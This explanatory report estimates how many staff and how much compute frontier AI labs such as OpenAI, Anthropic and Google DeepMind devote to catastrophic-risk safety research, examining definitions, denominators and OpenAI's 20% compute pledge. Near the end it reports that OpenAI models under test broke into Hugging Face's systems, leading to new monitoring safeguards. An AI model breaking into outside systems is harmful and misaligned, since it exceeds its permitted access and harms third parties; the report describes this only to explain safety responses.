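# Estimates of Frontier AI Labs' Spending and Headcount on Catastrophic-Risk Safety Research

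## What is being counted?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Much of its work is capabilities work, meaning research and engineering to make its models more able or more useful. Some of its staff do catastrophic-risk safety research, which aims to prevent people from using AI to cause mass casualties or from losing control of it. No lab appears to report regularly how many people, how much computing power or how much money it devotes to this research. Outsiders therefore estimate the figures from staff pages, public pledges, company accounts, publications and job postings. They often express the result as a safety share, which is safety resources divided by some total.

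People want these figures mainly because a small safety share looks like evidence that companies supply too little of a public good, one whose benefits also reach people who did not pay for it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) saw "a disturbing imbalance" in a rough estimate of the companies' staffing, with investment in safety roles tiny compared with spending on more powerful systems. Her opening examples of harm include plain errors and damage to users' mental health, which are not catastrophic risks in the usual sense. A reader who shares her worry and looks for a count of people working on loss of control has therefore unknowingly switched to a different question.

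### The companies

In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the research group Epoch AI names five companies or divisions as the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has owned since February 2026.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly adaptable model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold will probably cover more companies as chips get cheaper. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

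The harder problem in calculating a safety share is deciding who counts as part of the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies, so their total headcount is a usable denominator. Google DeepMind, however, is part of Alphabet, Meta's lab is part of a social media company, and SpaceXAI is part of a rocket company. A safety share based on all SpaceX staff would include launch engineers in the denominator. Parent-company employees who secure the lab's computers or write its policies may also do safety work without appearing on any page about the lab.

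### The research

California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model would foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

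Researchers often use "loss of control" to mean something worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report also describes a passive version, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control. A researcher who studies this version works on loss of control by the report's glossary, but probably falls outside California's definition, which requires a single incident.

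Catastrophic-risk safety research includes four main kinds of work. Alignment research aims to make models inclined to use their abilities as people intend. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to explain its outputs. Oversight research develops ways to monitor AI systems, sometimes using other AI systems, and to correct or halt them when they misbehave. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

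Whether a project belongs on that list depends on more than its technique. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's judgements of a model's answers as the reward in training. The method brings a model closer to what its developers intend, and it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell. There is no single correct way to divide such work between safety and product, but an estimator has to decide how to count it.

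### Narrow and broad counts

A narrow count includes only the people or resources devoted to catastrophic-risk research. A broad count adds safeguards (filters and other measures that stop a model from causing harm), product safety, security, policy and similar work. The broad count matches common usage. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. By that definition, someone who stops a chatbot from flattering its users into bad decisions works on safety. The narrow count better suits questions about catastrophe, but it leaves out people whose non-research work affects catastrophic risk.

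A narrow count can include some members of a team and exclude others. If a team runs a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, the researchers who devised it belong in a narrow count. The engineers who keep it running for millions of users protect against the same catastrophe, but they operate a product, so only a broad count includes them. Security staff are also hard to classify. Guarding a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour) reduces catastrophic risk, because a thief who copies them can train the safeguards away. But the lab would guard the weights anyway, because they are among its most valuable trade secrets.

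Some people split their time between safety and other work, so the usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same amount. An engineer who spends one day in five on safety is 0.2 FTE, while a plain headcount would count her as either one safety worker or none.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online survey of organisations inside and outside the labs, illustrates how people arrive at such numbers. Its author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research, then estimated its FTEs by "an intuitive guess". For the labs, the author included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. When a reader found the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly small, the author conceded that many other staff might work on safety some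 of the time. The omission could be large, because a hundred engineers who each spend one day a week on safety add up to 20 FTEs that a count of full-time teams would miss.

The total also depends on how broadly safety work is defined. Across the whole field, the survey estimates about 600 FTEs in technical research and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, so a reader could cite either 600 or 1,100. The 500 is less certain, because often only a fraction of the staff at those organisations focus on AI safety. In a discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the author said that the fraction used for each organisation was also a guess, and perhaps too high in some cases.

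### The choice of denominator

The broadest headcount total is all staff. It is popular largely because outsiders can often find it, but it includes sales, legal and customer support staff, whom labs hire in large numbers when revenue is growing fast. Research staff is a closer match for a narrow count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistics that labs could report about their own research. Its headcount of AI researchers would exclude business, operational, marketing and legal staff, as well as anyone who builds products on top of existing models. It would also be broken down by team, so readers could compare trust and safety with pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of making a model. Outsiders can only approximate this count, since a job title such as "member of technical staff" may cover both researchers and product engineers.

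Even research staff can be too broad a base for calculating safety's share. Google DeepMind, for example, employs scientists whose projects have little to do with frontier language models. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis, drew on published research. A commenter on it argued that the key question is what fraction of the work on frontier language models goes to safety, and added that labs publish little of that work.

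Two more totals measure computing power, or compute. Research compute is what a lab uses for experiments and training, while all compute also includes what it uses to serve customers. The distinction depends on what the compute is used for. Inference (generating outputs from a trained model) counts as research compute when it runs a lab's own AI agents to write code and conduct experiments, but not when it runs a customer's chatbot.

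Anthropic has published a safety share with a clear denominator. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed a way to report how a lab allocates its compute and gave a snapshot of its own allocation. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The same work would be a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. A broader definition of safety work could raise the share by including the safeguards that screen customers' requests, which run on serving compute rather than research compute.

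Estimates of total compute also depend on whether they count the chips a lab uses or the chips it owns. Epoch AI estimates the chips developers use, because some rent most of their capacity from other companies. Renting also affects estimates of spending. Rented compute, like salaries, is an operating expense, which is a cost of running a company in a given period. Buying chips or data centres is a capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets. Two labs that do identical work on identical chips will therefore have quite different accounts if one rents and the other buys. The buyer also records depreciation on its chips as an operating expense over the years it uses them, so adding capital expenditures to operating expenses over several years counts part of the cost twice.

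Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. A safety budget would have had to grow about ninetyfold to remain the same size relative to that spending, so even a tenfold increase would appear as a steep fall in the safety share.

### An invented lab

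Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, including 1,500 researchers. A narrow count gives 75 people, all researchers, and a broad count gives 250.

| | Narrow count (75) | Broad count (250) |
|---|---|---|
| Set against all staff (5,000) | 1.5% | 5% |
| Set against researchers (1,500) | 5% | about 17% |

The arithmetic is correct in all four cells, and the largest figure is eleven times the smallest. The 17% is unreliable as a share of the research staff because some of the 250 are policy staff, security engineers and others outside the 1,500. If 120 of the 250 were researchers, the consistent figure would be 120 out of 1,500, or 8%.

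The two cells that read 5% can mislead in a subtler way, because one divides a broad count by all staff and the other divides a narrow count by researchers. If one estimator reports 5% for this lab by the first method and another reports 5% for a rival by the second, the two labs will look the same. But if the rival also has 5,000 staff and 3,000 of them are researchers, it has 150 people on catastrophic-risk research, twice as many as the first lab.

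A share also differs from a ratio of safety to capabilities. Chan and colleagues count safety research as part of AI research and development, so the 1,500 researchers include the 75. The other 1,425 amount to 19 for each safety researcher. This is a ratio of safety to capabilities only if all of them do capabilities work, which is unlikely at a lab where some researchers study economics or policy.

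The share of staff working on safety also does not convert directly into a share of money. Suppose the invented lab spends 80% of its research budget on compute and 20% on pay. If the 75 safety researchers earn the average for researchers, they account for 5% of the pay. If they use 2% of the research compute, their share of the research budget is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5%, or 2.6%, about half of what the headcount suggests. Chan and colleagues propose that labs report compute's share of research spending as a sign of how far machines are replacing researchers. An outsider could use that figure to do this conversion for a real lab if the lab also disclosed how much of its research compute went to safety. As compute takes up more of the budget, the result moves towards 2% and the number of safety researchers affects it less.

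## How many people at the frontier labs work on catastrophic risk?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the clearest narrow count of the labs' safety staff. It estimates that Anthropic has 40 FTEs in technical safety research, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Those 90 FTEs are about 15% of the roughly 600 across the whole field. The list has no entry for xAI (now SpaceXAI), and its largest entry is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50.

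A separate list of non-technical work gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind 10 governance FTEs each. It has no entries for the other labs, although the author told a reader that more of them would be added. Adding these 20 governance staff to the 90 would give 110, but that total would mix a broad count at two labs with a narrow count, excluding governance staff, at the rest.

### The 2025 field count

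For the labs, the author also drew on research agendas, but the four figures are still guesses, all of them multiples of five. Those for Anthropic and Google DeepMind could easily be off by ten in either direction. The author assigns each organisation a single research category, so all 40 people at Anthropic are counted under interpretability. The category totals are therefore a poor guide to what the labs' safety researchers do.

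The text gives a total of 629 FTEs, but the bottom line of the table gives 645. The rows of the table add up to 629. The 645 is left over from the first version, which listed Apart Research, a safety research organisation, twice. Three organisations that closed in 2024 account for 25 of the 629, which leaves 604 active FTEs, the source of the rounded figure of 600. None of this affects the figures for the labs.

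A more serious concern is that the lab figures may be too low, which the author acknowledged because the companies had grown so quickly. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people by then. If so, the survey missed at least a quarter of the team, and the four labs had at least 100 FTEs in total. However, the reader gave no source or definition, and a team's headcount can include managers and support staff whom a count of researchers would leave out.

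### Growth since 2022

In 2022, the same author estimated that the field had about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. An increase from 300 to 604 technical FTEs in three years is about 26% a year. The author's growth rate for technical research is 21% a year, from an exponential curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. At that rate, the field doubles in a little under four years. The curve from the 2022 survey predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 120 fewer than the new count. Faster growth or a more thorough search for organisations could explain the difference.

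Neither rate measures growth inside the labs. To draw the curve, the author assumed that every organisation had always been the size it was in 2025, so the curve rises only when someone starts a new organisation. The author therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded, and 40 at Anthropic in 2021.

The assumption also inflates the estimates for the early years. The curve shows about 50 technical FTEs in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered 30 at most. The author agreed that 50 was too high and suggested that a more realistic model would start each organisation at one FTE and grow it linearly. Because the early figures are too high, the fitted growth rate is probably too low.

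Another reader noticed that the surveys' estimates for past years kept rising. The 2022 survey showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the 2025 survey showed more than 100 for the same year. The reader suggested that each new survey may find people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the current survey would also be missing people, and the size of past revisions would imply an undercount of 50 to 100%. The technical field would then have roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

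The author explained the revisions in two ways. The new survey covers more organisations, and it drops the 2022 survey's assumption of straight-line growth. The change in growth model is enough to explain the 2016 revision. The organisations on the 2025 list that existed in 2016 add up to 108 FTEs at their present sizes. If each had instead started at one FTE and grown steadily, they would have had about 34 in 2016, well within the old estimate. The 2016 revision is therefore very weak evidence that the survey is missing people today.

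The field count may still be too low, since researchers at universities and at companies without a safety label are easy to miss. Correcting this would mean adding organisations to the list, but the four labs are already on it. Even if the field is twice as large, that wouldn't justify doubling the labs' 90 FTEs to 180, because a higher figure for the labs requires evidence about people inside them.

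### Olson's count

Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026 gave a much higher number, though she wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might still fit on one transatlantic flight. Her figures circulate mainly second hand. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news-curation site, reports that she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose her method, and the column does not define "safety".

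Mentat also gives about 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If both figures are part of Olson's count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 people between them. The field survey, about six months earlier, counted 70 at those two labs and 15 at OpenAI. On that assumption, Olson's count is about two and a half times the survey's for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but thirteen times for OpenAI. OpenAI had the smallest safety staff of the three in the survey, but in Olson's count it has more than the other two combined.

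Six months of hiring could hardly explain the gap between the survey's 15 and the 200. "Safety" most likely covered more kinds of work at OpenAI than at the other labs, in which case the 373 adds a broad count of one lab to narrower counts of others. Replacing the 200 with the survey's 15 would lower the total to about 188 and the safety share to 1.7%, half the published figure. The share is therefore a poor basis for comparing the labs, and Mentat points out that an average also hides how few safety staff xAI has.

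The denominator of 11,000 staff is also uncertain. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about Olson's column, puts OpenAI's total staff at about 4,500 in March 2026. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) puts Anthropic's at roughly 5,000 in June. Together these make about 9,500, which would leave only 1,500 of the 11,000 for Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic was hiring fast and probably had fewer people in March than in June, so the figures do not necessarily conflict. But if the 11,000 was out of date when Olson used it, the true safety share was below 3.4% even on her definition.

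### Fifteen or 200 at OpenAI

The figure of 200 has better support than the rest of Olson's count. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He was testifying in the court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter takes a broad view of what safety covers, as Fortune (2025) reported.

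He also described the teams' work. Safety systems works on guardrails and evaluations, preparedness handles the company's framework for severe risks, and alignment helps train models in line with human values. Model policy writes the document on how OpenAI's models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations.

This list explains most of the gap between 15 and 200. Someone who investigates misuse of ChatGPT or drafts rules for how a model should answer medical questions works on safety by Kolter's definition but does not do catastrophic-risk research. The field survey was meant to exclude such people.

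But part of the gap probably exists because the survey undercounts. It counts organisations that specialise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's preparedness and safety systems teams must include people who do similar work. If a quarter of Kolter's 200 did catastrophic-risk research, the narrow count would be 50, more than three times the survey's figure. The reported testimony does not divide the 200 among the teams, so the quarter is only an illustration.

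Kolter was better placed than any outsider to know the total, and he was testifying in court. But a company whose commitment to its mission is on trial has some reason to define safety broadly, so his 200 is best treated as a good count of people working on safety in a broad sense. The figure in Mentat's summary matches his, but this is reassuring only if the two came from different sources, and both could have come from the company.

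Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Safety Researchers* lists a still higher figure of 650 safety researchers at the company in December 2025, but marks it as unverifiable. The figure deserves no weight because, according to its source, OpenAI had not disclosed the size of its safety teams. The source does mention about 1,000 employees who received retention bonuses, but they were spread across applied engineering, scaling and safety.

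### Counts by OpenAI's own staff

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, estimated that the company had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft. Hilton also reported that the company's main alignment group had seven members at the end of 2020, excluding interpretability researchers.

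In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had gone from about 30 to about 16 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people. He thought people had left without coordinating, "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

These counts rise from 7 in 2020 to 30 in 2022, then fall from about 30 to 16 in 2024, and the field survey's count for 2025 is 15. The series is less consistent than it looks, because three people produced it using different definitions. Hilton's 30 included researchers who worked on the behaviour of models already in use, some of whom Kokotajlo might not have counted. Kokotajlo's comparison is more reliable because he presumably used the same definition for both dates. His estimates call for some caution because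 he is a critic of the company, but he had worked there and knew many of the people involved.

The staff counts also show how inaccurate the survey's estimates for past years are. Its growth curve puts OpenAI at 15 safety researchers in every year from 2016 onwards, which is about twice the size of the main alignment group in 2020 and half of Hilton's figure for 2022.

Hilton added a note in March 2026 saying that many of the claims in his post were no longer true of OpenAI. He also warned that the company's leaders tend to make misleading statements. His figures remain useful as history, but the 30 is not reliable as a current count.

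### Departures and reorganisations

When a lab's safety staff depart or a team closes, a headcount should fall only by the number of people who left the company or moved to other work. OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and its AGI readiness team, but Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of that research. In February 2026, the company also disbanded a group called Mission Alignment, Intelligibberish reported. Counting by team name would subtract everyone on a closed team, including any members who continued the same work elsewhere in the company.

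Researchers also move between labs. Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, and most of OpenAI's interpretability work then stopped. OpenAI's count of safety researchers fell, but the total across the labs may not have changed. However, none of the seven members of OpenAI's main alignment group was at Anthropic in 2022, and four were still at OpenAI.

OpenAI's safety staff became harder to count from outside after a reorganisation in July 2026. The company merged safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Her department now includes people who do capabilities work, so its total headcount would overstate the number of safety staff.

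The same article reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and called him the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to go in two years. Losing five or six people barely changes a total of 200, though it may do more harm than the number suggests. The memo announcing the change also acknowledged that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. If the safety staff stayed the same size, it would have more models to test and less time for each.

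In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers said it had removed them for putting safety before its corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Three people are 1.5% of Kolter's figure of 200 but 20% of the field survey's count of 15. The 20% figure is right only if all three did the kind of work included in the survey and its count was still accurate a year later.

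A single resignation could matter more at xAI. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led both research and safety, left in February 2026. The company lost another cofounder and at least six other researchers within weeks. If xAI had three safety staff, losing one would cut the team by a third. But because Ba also ran research, an FTE count should have included only part of his time, and a headcount based on job titles might have missed him.

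### Growth in safety staff and total staff

The labs' total staff has grown far faster than the technical safety field, whose 21 to 26% growth mostly reflects organisations outside the labs. The Information reported that during 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and Anthropic had roughly 5,000 in June 2026. Since the end of 2023, then, OpenAI's staff has more than doubled each year on average and Anthropic's has about tripled.

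Comparing OpenAI's 2022 and 2026 figures as shares of its staff avoids most of the problems with definitions. Hilton's 145 researchers were around half the organisation in 2022, which implies about 290 staff. His 30 alignment researchers were therefore about 10% of the company. In 2026, Kolter's broader count of 200 was about 4.4% of 4,500 staff. Even if all 200 did catastrophic-risk research, their share of the company would be less than half the share that alignment researchers alone had in 2022. Using the field survey's count of 15, the 2026 share would be about 0.3%.

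This comparison may overstate the fall. Some of the alignment work that Hilton counted also improved products, and if OpenAI now does such work in teams that it does not label as safety, Kolter's figure would leave it out.

The choice of denominator matters more, because a safety team doesn't have to grow in proportion to sales and support staff. In 2022, alignment made up about 21% of researchers. OpenAI does not appear to publish its current number of researchers, but the 200 would be a smaller share if it now has more than about 970. That seems likely for a lab of its size, though a fall in the share of researchers is less certain than the fall in the share of all staff.

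A safety team can grow while its share of the company's staff falls. Kolter's figure is consistent with OpenAI having several times as many catastrophic-risk researchers as it did in 2022, and only the narrow counts by Kokotajlo and the field survey suggest that it has fewer. There is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff has not kept pace with the company's growth, but whether OpenAI has cut that staff since 2022 depends on which count is right.

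OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish. At that size, it would need about 355 safety staff to keep them at 4.4% of its workforce. If it still had 200, their share would drop to 2.5%.

The evidence on Anthropic is much thinner. The field survey gives one narrow count, 40 people in 2025, and its growth curve repeats that number for earlier years. Dividing 40 by the company's 5,000 staff in June 2026 gives 0.8%, but the company was tripling in size every year. If safety hiring had kept pace, the count would have been well above 40 by then.

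Comparing safety researchers with capabilities researchers would be fairer than comparing them with all staff. One reader of the field survey estimated growth in capabilities researchers at 30 to 40% a year, compared with the survey's 21% for safety researchers. The fitted 21% is probably too low, so the real difference may be small. But even a small difference compounds. In three years, a field growing 26% a year doubles, while one growing 35% a year becomes about 2.5 times as large. These rates are for whole fields, and the frontier labs may have hired capabilities researchers much faster.

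### The main counts

A reasonable guess is that between 100 and 400 people at the frontier labs worked full-time on catastrophic-risk research in the spring of 2026. The lower figure is the survey's 90, raised to allow for a larger team at Google DeepMind. The upper figure is Olson's 373, plus a few for Meta. The upper figure would be too high if many of the 373 work on ordinary product safety, as at least some at OpenAI surely do, but it could be too low if her count missed people at Anthropic. Neither figure includes staff who spend only part of their time on safety.

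The 2025 dates in the table are those of the survey, and "undefined" means that no definition accompanies the figure.

| Lab | Count | Date | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 2022 | Alignment researchers, by an employee's rough count | Hilton |
| OpenAI | About 16, down from about 30 | August 2024 | Staff working on AGI safety, by a former employee's count | Fortune |
| OpenAI | 15 FTEs | 2025 | Full-time technical safety research | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
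| OpenAI | About 200 | May 2026 | All safety teams, including model policy and investigations | The Verge Today |
| Anthropic | 40 FTEs | 2025 | Full-time technical safety research | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs | 2025 | Full-time technical safety research | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Google DeepMind | More than 40 | 2025 | "Safety team", undefined | A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
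| Meta | 5 FTEs | 2025 | Full-time technical safety research | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | March 2026 | "Safety team", undefined | Mentat |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | About 373 | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, undefined | Olson, as reported by Mentat |

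## How much computing power do the labs give to safety?

A lab can hire safety researchers without giving them enough chips to run their experiments, so headcounts alone don't measure its safety effort. The best-known figure for safety compute is 20%, which OpenAI has used for three different things: a pledge in 2023, an answer to US senators in 2024 and an estimate in 2026 of what it costs to monitor its models. None of these is the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety research.

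| Date | 20% of what | Purpose | Grows with OpenAI's compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Compute secured by that date | Aligning superintelligent AI, over four years | No |
| Summer 2024 | The same stock in the company's letter, unspecified in its chief executive's post | Safety efforts across the company | No in the letter, unclear in the post |
| August 2026 | The inference compute that OpenAI monitors | Monitoring | Yes, if monitoring expands with it |

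### The 2023 pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and promised to devote, over four years, "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

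Because the pledge covered compute secured "to date", OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, however much it bought afterwards. The South China Morning Post dropped those two words and wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of everything the company would have until 2027.

The pledge was for aligning superintelligence, so it covered more than one team's budget but less than everything OpenAI calls safety. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the new team's work would be in addition to existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms.

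OpenAI did not explain how it would spread the promised compute over the four years. A source quoted in Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said the team itself never found out. The promise could have meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

### Refused requests

Kahn's article appeared in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between these reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew,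 the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

Leike gave a similar account under his own name. In posts about leaving OpenAI, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), who had also worked at OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Neither man gave a figure in these statements. Kahn's anonymous sources may include people who also spoke publicly, so these accounts are not necessarily independent.

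The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five told Kahn that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over its allocation. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the dispute over Altman's dismissal explains only part of the shortage.

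OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike in a post that thanked him and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "world-class security". The passages Kahn quoted do not address the compute complaint.

The evidence that OpenAI gave the team far less compute than the team expected is strong, since several insiders agree and the company did not contradict them at the time. The evidence that OpenAI had already broken its promise is weaker, because fewer than 11 of the 48 months had passed. If the team had received, say, 4% of the 2023 stock, it would have been badly short on the first reading of the pledge, slightly short on the second, and ahead of schedule on the third. Closing the team made the lenient readings less plausible, because the main intended user of the compute no longer existed and OpenAI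 could keep its promise only through other teams.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had seen OpenAI shift its focus from research toward commercial products. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI needed a great deal of compute, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The article gives no figure for safety compute. According to the article, she dated the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but Kahn's date of May 2024 is more reliable because he was writing that week.

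### The answer to the Senate

In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to give safety research "20 percent of its computing resources" and, if not, what the true figure was. Their letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024) cited the original announcement and Kahn's article but left out the announcement's qualifier, "secured to date". The senators were therefore asking about 20 percent of OpenAI's current resources, which the company had never promised.

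According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise. His letter described a commitment of "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", to be used over several years. Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant this to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. He did not give the percentage the senators had asked for.

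The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV. The post no longer referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured or to when it had secured it.

OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected many teams to take part, which supports Kwon's point about the team. But the 2024 wording, "safety efforts across our company", covers much more than aligning superintelligence. It could include filters on ChatGPT and investigations of misuse, which the 2023 announcement explicitly separated from the new team's work. OpenAI could therefore count work it was already doing, whereas the 2023 wording required it to find new compute for a particular research problem.

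### How a fixed amount shrinks

When the four years end in July 2027, the pledged compute would be a very small part of OpenAI's total even if the company kept its pledge in full. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. If its total compute grew at the same rate from 2023, it would be 27 times as large after three years, and 20% of the original stock would be about 0.7% of the new total (20% ÷ 27). If OpenAI spread the 20% over four years at 5% a year, the share would be about 0.2%.

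| Years since the pledge | Total compute (2023 = 1) | 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 5% of the 2023 stock every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 81 | 0.2% | 0.06% |

A pledge of a fixed amount of compute also gives a lab a reason to delay. The compute that would have taken up a fifth of OpenAI's chips in 2023 takes up less than a hundredth of them three years later, so the pledge gets easier to keep each year the company waits. Delay also makes the compute less useful to the researchers, because frontier models keep growing and the same chips can run fewer experiments on them.

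The threefold rate probably understates the shrinkage, because it measures spending and a dollar buys more computing power each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. By its estimates, OpenAI's capacity grew roughly 17-fold, from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600, or 1.2% of the 2025 total, compared with 2.2% in the table. The senators' version of the promise, a fifth of current resources, would have been about 349,000.

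These figures depend on what OpenAI meant by "secured". If the word covered chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received, the pledge was based on more chips than the company was using in July 2023. If OpenAI already had contracts by then for everything it was running at the end of 2024, about 386,000 H100 equivalents, a fifth of that would be 77,000, or 4.4% of the 2025 total. Even on this generous assumption, the pledge comes to less than a quarter of the share that "20%" suggests.

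### The cost of monitoring

The 20% figure that OpenAI published in August 2026 measures something else. OpenAI paused some training and tightened its safeguards after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why. One new safeguard monitors the riskiest work and is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

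OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies between workloads, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company would not bill customers for this overhead.

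Because the 20% overhead is relative to the workloads being monitored, monitoring must take less than 20% of OpenAI's total compute. If a lab has 100,000 chips and monitors the inference running on 25,000 of them, the monitors need another 5,000 chips, or 5% of the total. Even if every chip ran either monitored inference or the monitors, the monitors would use one chip in six, or about 17%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly gave the overhead as relative to the monitored workloads, but then referred to "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", which is more than that maximum.

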